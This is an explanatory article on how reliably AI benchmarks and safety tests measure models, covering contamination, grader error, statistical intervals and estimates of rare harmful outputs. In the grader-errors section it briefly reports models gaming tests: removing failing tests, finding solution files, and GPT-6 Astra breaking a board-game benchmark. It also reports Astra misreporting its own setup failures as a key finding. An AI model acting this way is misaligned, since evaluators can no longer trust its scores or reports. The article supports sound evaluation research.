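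| Metric | Exact match, alone or with other metrics | 81.3% |
| Metric | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Claim | Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Claim | Comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |

The first two rows together mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that experts widely accept. This matters most for properties such as harmlessness. If two research groups define harmlessness differently, a model can improve on one group's benchmark and get worse on the other's, even if neither group made a mistake.

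Random sampling of items was also rare, so a confidence interval would usually apply only to more items of the same kind. Most of the articles did not report one.

These percentages describe what authors reported in conference papers, so a benchmark can be good even if its paper doesn't discuss validity. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some used in announcements of new models. Still, the reviewers found at least one weakness in nearly every paper, and moderate disagreement between coders would not remove a pattern that broad.

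### Contamination and private test sets

Contamination makes a benchmark score a less reliable measure of ability because a model can answer correctly without having the ability being tested. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's items and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%, and the score alone doesn't show how much of that came from memorisation.

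Deleting exact copies of benchmark items from the training data doesn't fully solve contamination, because the model may have seen a closely related problem or part of a solution. Bean and colleagues also point out that a popular benchmark, like any test set, becomes less informative with reuse, because the whole field's training methods come to suit it even if no developer trains on its items.

When researchers wrote a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on it, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. But new items can turn out harder than the old ones despite every effort to match them, as in the ImageNet replication. A drop is most convincing as evidence of memorising when it is large for some models and absent for others of similar ability.

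One remedy is a canary string, a random sequence of characters that authors put into their benchmark's files. Developers can discard any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a finished model can complete it. The string gives no protection once somebody copies the questions without it. Authors can also have a program generate new questions for every test.

Another remedy is to keep the questions private. In the summer of 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. The programme tests models on blind datasets in a sequestered environment, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). It begins with models that analyse images in three domains, including quantum science. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program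 to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and will widen over four phases. NIST has warned against overinterpreting the early results because they come from relatively few datasets and tasks.

That warning applies to private tests in general. Keeping a test secret prevents models from memorising it, but doesn't improve its content validity, and it stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. It also can't prevent selective reporting. Kearns cites research showing that companies distorted model comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, by publishing only some of their models' results.

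### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A benchmark can saturate well below 100%, because most contain some faulty or ambiguous items. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, saturated at 94%.

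The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores shows how quickly the information disappears. If $s$ is the score as a fraction and $\alpha$ the benchmark's slope, the score rises with capability $C$ at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dC} = \alpha\, s(1-s).$$

The score rises with model ability at a rate of 0.25α when the score is 50%, and about 0.02α when it is 98%. The same improvement in a model therefore moves the score about 13 times as far in the middle of the range as near the top. Two models that score 98% and 99% may differ greatly in ability, or only in their answers to one badly worded question.

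Benchmark authors usually respond with harder items, which may not stay hard for long. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The leading models scored under 1% at launch, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Within six months, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

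Adding a second measurement can keep a benchmark useful for longer, because two models that both finish every task can still differ in how efficiently they do it. Besides the score, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the cost of each run and the number of actions the model took, which was lower than the median human's on 96% of levels.

Saturation also exposes weak claims about what a benchmark measures. ARC Prize says its series measures the remaining gap between current systems and artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human does. Read literally, this means a perfect score would show that the gap has closed. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but denied that it proves general intelligence, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize builds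 a new generation of the test as models advance, which supports the more modest reading that a perfect score means only that this set of games can no longer measure the gap.

### Prompts and answer formats

Human exams rely on people mostly giving the same answer when a question is rephrased. Language models are less consistent. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed performance. A score from one wording is therefore only one of a range of possible scores, and adding more questions in the same style won't show how wide that range is.

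The required answer format can cause a similar error. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output, such as the data format JSON, which can be difficult to produce in itself. Suppose model A solves 90 of 100 problems but puts a fifth of its correct answers in sentences that the scoring program can't read. Model B solves 80 and formats them all correctly. B will score 80% and A 72%, although A solved more problems.

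Whether this is a fault depends on the claim the score is used to support. A company that feeds answers directly into other software needs correct formatting and may rightly prefer B. For a claim about mathematical ability, Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries. They also recommend including several phrasings of the same question.

### One model, two setups

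Testers also choose the scaffold, and for models that work through many steps this can matter more than the wording. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

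| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard setup (nearest $1,000) | Cost, provider adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points in the standard setup but made almost no difference with the adapter. A tester who used only the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters for these games.

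The gap remained in the next version. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Fable therefore leads in the standard setup, although Astra's score with the adapter is the highest of the three.

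The International Network's guide distinguishes between how testers score outputs and how they generate them. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, because otherwise they are partly comparing the graders. How strictly they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on the question. Fixed prompts and settings show how models compare under the same conditions, but to learn what a model is capable of, a tester has to find conditions that suit it, which is the aim of capability elicitation.

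By this reasoning, both ARC-AGI-3 results are sound. The 100% score is evidence that Astra can solve these games when it keeps its reasoning. It can't show that Astra is better than Fable, because Fable did not have a setup adapted to it. The standard result supports a comparison, but only under a setup that discards earlier reasoning. This may hurt one model more than the other if it relies more heavily on that reasoning.

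### Errors by automated graders

Exact-match scoring works for numerical answers but not for essays. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of the benchmarks used a language model to grade open-ended answers, and 13.0% used human ratings. Model graders are cheap and can grade many answers, but their mistakes can change how models compare.

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A model that gives good answers 60% of the time then scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%, and one that gives them 70% of the time scores 72.5%. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.5. The order can also change if the grader is more lenient towards one model than the other. Such leniency is plausible when the grader is a model, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

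The International Network recommends that testers compare the grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders and a technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses the human sample to correct the overall score. If $g$ is the grader's verdict and $h$ the human's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected pass rate for $N$ answers, $n$ of which humans have also marked, is

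$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j).$$

For example, suppose a grader passes 80% of 5,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it passes 79% and the human markers pass 70%. The correction is therefore minus 9 points, which lowers the estimated pass rate to 71%. The tester needs such a sample for each model, since a single correction wouldn't account for the grader favouring some models over others. The guide gives no minimum level of agreement between grader and humans, so testers have to decide when a grader is good enough.

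When a program checks answers by fixed rules, a model can also satisfy the rules without doing the task. The guide lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, removed failing tests from a programming task or found solution files left in the test environment. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. Cutting off internet access and reading transcripts of what the model did both help. When there are too many transcripts to read, a second model can scan them for cheating, but testers then have to check the scanner against human labels too.

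### Benchmarks and paid work

Many people use benchmark scores to predict how well a model will do useful work. Epoch AI tested that assumption on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong and colleagues graded the output against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

In October 2026, the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean two thirds of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report would still earn partial credit if scored by the number of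 criteria met, but an employer would have to reject it.

The following month Hong tested newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Someone who relied on the index to choose a model for this kind of work would have missed that difference.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, so a couple of bad failures can move the average a long way. The tasks also come from one small research organisation. On their GDPx suite, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Both suites imitate real work, yet they rank different models first. Realistic tasks improve external validity for the jobs they resemble, but a company with different jobs still needs its own evidence.

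The average also depends on which tasks stay in the collection. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks makes sense for tracking what remains difficult, but the average will then understate how much of the work models can do.

### Recommended practice

Public bodies have begun to write this advice down. In January 2026 NIST published a draft called NIST AI 800-2, with voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement, divides them into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the International Network's guide, from July, still refers readers to the draft.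 The guide builds on it and addresses outside testers who use existing benchmarks. Its main steps are these:

1. Decide why the test is necessary. Comparing models before a purchase and estimating the risk of misuse call for different tests.
2. Define the ability in advance, including what the definition leaves out, and measure its component skills separately.
3. Survey the available benchmarks and read their items by hand where possible. Check that the difficulty suits the models and that the risk of contamination is acceptable.
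4. Decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, because the wish to automate can push testers towards whatever a machine can score.
5. Split the items. Use two to five for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score.
6. Run a small trial, compare the result with published scores and investigate large discrepancies before paying for the full test.

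If a tester tries 30 prompts and reports the best score on the same items, that score partly reflects luck, as it does when a researcher reuses a test set. The split prevents this error, but it leaves only 60 to 90 items of a 300-item benchmark for the final score. The guide therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and with a very large benchmark the tuning portion can be much smaller.

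The guide does not cover how to interpret results, although that is the step where people use a score to support a claim. Bean and colleagues' checklist covers more of this step. It recommends that benchmark authors check whether models fail because they lack the ability being tested. If most errors on a reasoning test come from misread instructions, the test is partly measuring something other than reasoning, and its authors should change it or narrow the claim.

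In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing reviews of existing benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that one benchmark was graded "Verified" and three "Flawed", while four others had too little information for a verdict. NIST's second draft, from August, describes how an organisation can assemble tests around its own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

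### The case for benchmarks

Critics of benchmarks have to say what should replace them. The usual alternative is to try a model briefly and form an impression, which nobody else can repeat. Kearns points out that most benchmarks are public, so others can reproduce and check the results. Many of the faults described above came to light this way. NIST adds that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

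Kearns also argues that the faults of individual benchmarks matter less when many benchmarks are averaged. Users want to know whether a model can do mathematics, and a flawed test is still one measurement of that. If each of $B$ benchmarks has its own independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. If nine such benchmarks are each off by about 6 points, their average is off by about 2.

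This works only for independent errors. If a developer's training inflates all nine scores by 5 points, it also inflates the average by 5 points. Reusing items makes shared errors more likely, and 42.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took some items from older benchmarks. Adding a tenth benchmark built from the other nine would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

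The case for using benchmark scores is strongest when comparing versions of one model. If a developer runs the same items with the same settings before and after an update, they don't need to settle what the benchmark measures. If the score falls from 85% to 70%, something has probably gone wrong, and the items the model newly fails are a good place to start looking for the cause.

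## How many test cases are enough?

A drop from 85% to 70% after an update is clear with almost no statistical analysis, but most decisions are harder. A developer may have to choose between two versions whose scores differ by 2 points, or decide whether a harmful answer that never appeared in testing is rare enough to accept. A thousand test cases can be plenty for choosing between the versions but almost useless for judging how rare the harmful answer is.

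### Accuracy on these items and on others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of items. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the items of that kind that the benchmark might have included.

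Suppose a model gets 83 of 100 items right and always gives the same answer to the same item. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%, because repeating the test will give the same score. Another 100 items of the same kind might include more that it can't answer, so its generalised accuracy is 83% plus or minus 7.4 points.

Suppose a different model has an 83% chance of getting any item right on any attempt. Its score changes from run to run, and after one run the margin is 7.4 points for both quantities. Ten attempts at every item would cut both margins to 2.3 points, because every item is equally hard for this model.

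Real models fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score accordingly. Let $x_i$ be the model's average score on item $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of a single attempt around that average. With $n$ items and $K$ attempts at each,

$$\text{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{nK}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{generalised}} = \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{nK}.$$

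The extra term, $\text{Var}(x)/n$, accounts for the fact that items differ in difficulty, so another set might have been easier or harder. It widens the interval for generalised accuracy, and only adding items can shrink the term. Miller works out a case in which the chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one attempt per item, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

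Instead turning down the model's temperature, the setting for how randomly it chooses words, may not help. In a true-or-false version of the same case, a temperature of zero removes the inconsistency but makes every item a certain success or a certain failure, so $\text{Var}(x)$ triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then no lower than with a single attempt at the normal temperature, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

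Most people who read a score care about generalised accuracy. Its interval covers only sampling error, though, and has no bearing on construct validity.

### Separating hard items from inconsistent answers

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version works like this:

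1. The tester runs every item several times on every language model and records each answer as right or wrong.
2. The method gives each language model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $d_i$. The difference between them sets the chance $p$ of a right answer, through $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_m - d_i$.
3. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve of unknown width.
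4. A program looks for the abilities and the width that make the recorded answers most probable. If the models nearly always pass some items and nearly always fail others, a wide curve fits best. If every item gives a mixture of passes and failures, a narrow one does.
5. Averaging $p$ over the whole fitted curve, including difficulties that no item in the benchmark happens to have, gives the generalised accuracy.

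The width of the curve measures how much the items differ. An item's $p$ determines how inconsistent its results are, with the result being a coin toss at $p = 0.5$ and nearly certain at $p = 0.99$.

The team tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the results on GPQA Diamond with those of simpler methods. The methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalised accuracy were valid, but averaging repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly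 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In these cases, one model really did better on the benchmark's questions, but that isn't good evidence that it would do better on a new set of questions.

Separating difficulty from inconsistency can also help a tester decide whether to use additional runs on new questions or on repeated attempts at the same ones. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more from question to question, so adding questions would help most there. On the logic task, the models were less consistent on the same question, which makes repeated attempts more useful. The fitted difficulties were also only weakly related to the difficulty labels that GPQA Diamond's question writers had assigned.

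The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that task difficulties follow a bell curve. If the difficulties actually fall into two clumps, the interval may be too narrow, although NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check. Repeated runs are also expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a related statistical model to 5 runs per task and reports that its estimates track a reference based on 80 runs.

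### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 82% on the same 1,000 items. If a tester treats the scores as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$2 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1{,}000}} = 2 \pm 3.4 \text{ points},$$

which is compatible with A being the better model.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Most of the uncertainty comes from which items happened to be in the test, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison removes that shared part by looking at the difference on each item. If both models are right, or both wrong, the difference is zero. Suppose they disagree on 60 items, and B is right on 40 of those and A on 20. The differences have a variance of $0.06 - 0.02^2 = 0.0596$, so the interval is

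$$2 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.0596}{1{,}000}} = 2 \pm 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

B's lead now looks real. It is like getting 40 heads in 60 coin tosses, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven only about 1.4% of the time.

Sixty disagreements is a low number, however. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's own score. For a model at 80% on 1,000 items, that gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2.5 points, equivalent to about 160 disagreements. A lead of 2 points would then be inconclusive, and the tester would need around 1,500 items to settle it. Pairing helps most when the models are closely related, such as two versions of the same model.

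Averaging several answers to each question also helps, especially when combined with pairing. According to Wang, for a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that averaging is so effective because inconsistent answers usually add more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. These data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for harmful behaviour.

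### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas assume independent items, but benchmark items are often related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between items in the same group. On DROP, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. Since precision depends on the square root of the sample size, DROP's questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

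*evalci* (2026) introduces a program for paired and clustered comparisons. The error bars that papers do report may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the example above, the margin of error would be between 2.5 and 3.8 points instead of 1.5, and B's lead would no longer be significant.

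### When nothing goes wrong

The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable when failures are rare. If a model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 trials, its measured harm rate and standard error are both 0, which would mean that harm is impossible.

A better approach is to ask which harm rates would make a clean result surprising. If each trial has a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

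$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = -2.996 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise that bound to about 0.16%. A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

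A failure rate of one in a million produces about 100 failures in 100 million conversations. The test of 3,000 trials would miss such a failure 99.7% of the time. It also can't rule out rates just under 0.1%, which would mean almost 100,000 failures in as many conversations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure in one message per million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

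### How much a clean result should change a decision

An upper bound excludes high rates, but a developer often wants to know whether a new model is safer than the alternative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets this up as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the harm rate is $p_u$, which is too high, or it is $p_s = r\,p_u$, which is acceptable. With $r = 0.5$, the acceptable rate is half the other. The likelihood ratio for a result with no harmful answers is

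$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n,$$

and the odds of the model being too risky after the test are the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. A ratio of 1 means that the test has provided no evidence.

Kaur applies this to a benchmark the size of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If the question is whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result gives a ratio of 0.07. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%, so the evidence is strong. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person would lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

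The formula also gives the number of clean trials needed to make the ratio as small as a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

| Higher harm rate (the acceptable rate is half of it) | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
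| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the developer should require a hundredfold cut in the odds that it is unsafe. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, which is enough for a hundredfold cut at a failure rate of 1% but not at 0.1%.

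With a limit of 100,000 trials and $r = 0.5$, the boundary is near 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds, and Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. But the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a higher limit lowers the boundary. A million short questions at one cent each would cost $10,000 and lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million. For long tasks with tools, at $10 each, even 100,000 trials would cost $1 million.

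Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour the lower of the two harm rates being compared. A model with the higher rate would average about five harmful answers and one with the lower rate between two and three, so a single harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful answer favours the higher one, with a ratio of 1.54.

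### Independent trials and a fixed scoring rule

Kaur's results, like the rule of three, assume independent trials. Safety benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. For groups of $m$ prompts with correlation $\rho$ between their results, the usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153. As a rough guide, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

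Testers can also count the wrong thing. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate of harmful responses.

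The other assumption is that the scoring rule is fixed. The rule defines what counts as a failure, so the failure rate depends on it. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers can raise the rate enough to measure with a feasible number of trials. If borderline answers are 100 times as common as harmful ones, a rate of one in a million becomes one in 10,000, which 30,000 trials with no failures can bound. But the tester needs separate evidence for the factor of 100 to convert that result back into a bound of one in a million on harmful answers.

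The grader's mistakes matter much more for rare failures than for common ones. Suppose a model fails once in a million trials and its grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Three million trials will produce about 3 real failures and 3,000 false alarms. People can check 3,000 flagged answers by hand, but they can't check 3 million for failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no flags put an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a procedure that estimates both of the grader's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and adjusts the pass mark to match. For very rare failures, that sample may have to include failures that testers provoked, and the grader might detect those more easily.

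### A more discriminating test

The same formula applies when testers try to make the model fail. Let $q_1$ be the chance that their procedure produces a harmful answer if the model is unsafe, and $q_0$ the chance if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio after one unsuccessful attempt is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$.

Suppose a skilled team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is then one ninth as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). By Kaur's calculation, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to reach the same ratio, if the harm rate is 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. Each prompt adds little evidence because either kind of model would probably respond harmlessly. A failure is more informative when the procedure usually succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against acceptable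 ones.

A team's failure is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the team succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five independent failures in a row give a ratio of about 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure doesn't help distinguish them. Kaur therefore recommends measuring $q_1$ on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and estimating $q_0$ as well. The percentages here are invented, and few developers publish the real ones.

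The comparison with 4,400 prompts is limited in two ways. A skilled attacker bases each attempt on the last, so a hundred attempts in one campaign count as one trial, and repeating the trial means starting again with different people. The two tests may also measure different things. A failed campaign is evidence about whether a determined attacker can get a harmful answer, while clean prompts are evidence about how often such prompts produce one. A developer may need to know both.

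### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Testers can measure how close a model comes to a rare failure without waiting for one to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request every time in a short test and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying.

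Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the team studied how the highest one grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they found that approximately

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They estimated the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

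For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from $-6$ to $-4$. If the same factor holds, two more tenfold increases bring it to $-2.67$ and then $-1.78$. The forecast from testing only 1,000 queries is therefore that the worst of 100,000 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%.

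Jones and colleagues tried this on requests to four Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all the settings they tried, which included test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% came that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

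In most of these experiments the "behaviour" was one particular harmful sentence, whose probability the team could compute directly. A real model can give the same harmful information in countless ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the total probability of a harmful answer with a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample $k$ answers $x_i$ from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

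$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. On five small open models, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

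When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one request, the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised the model's estimated risk of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester who only repeats one wording can therefore miss nearly all of the risk.

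Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries, with good results. Their task was easier than that of Jones and colleagues because the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both sets.

At lower failure rates, the errors grow. Liu and colleagues generate answers in stages from the original model and, at each stage, copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. For a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the estimates from their best variant averaged within 1% of the reference over 40 runs. The standard deviation across runs was larger than the rate itself, so the close agreement was partly luck, and a single run could be far off. The most efficient variant needed about half as many samples as simply running the model.

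In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested methods for estimating even lower failure rates, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models of one to four layers. Some methods often returned zero because they never found an input that caused the failure, while another tended to overestimate the rate. They suggest that a method that overestimates may be the better choice where a missed failure would be catastrophic.

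Many of these methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one answer in ten exceeds a first level of severity, one in ten of those exceeds a second, and so on for six levels, the final event has a probability of one in a million. The tester searches for new prompts near those that reached each level, so never has to sample a million at random. The team used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so the rates can be used to compare models but not to forecast how often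 the problem will occur in use.

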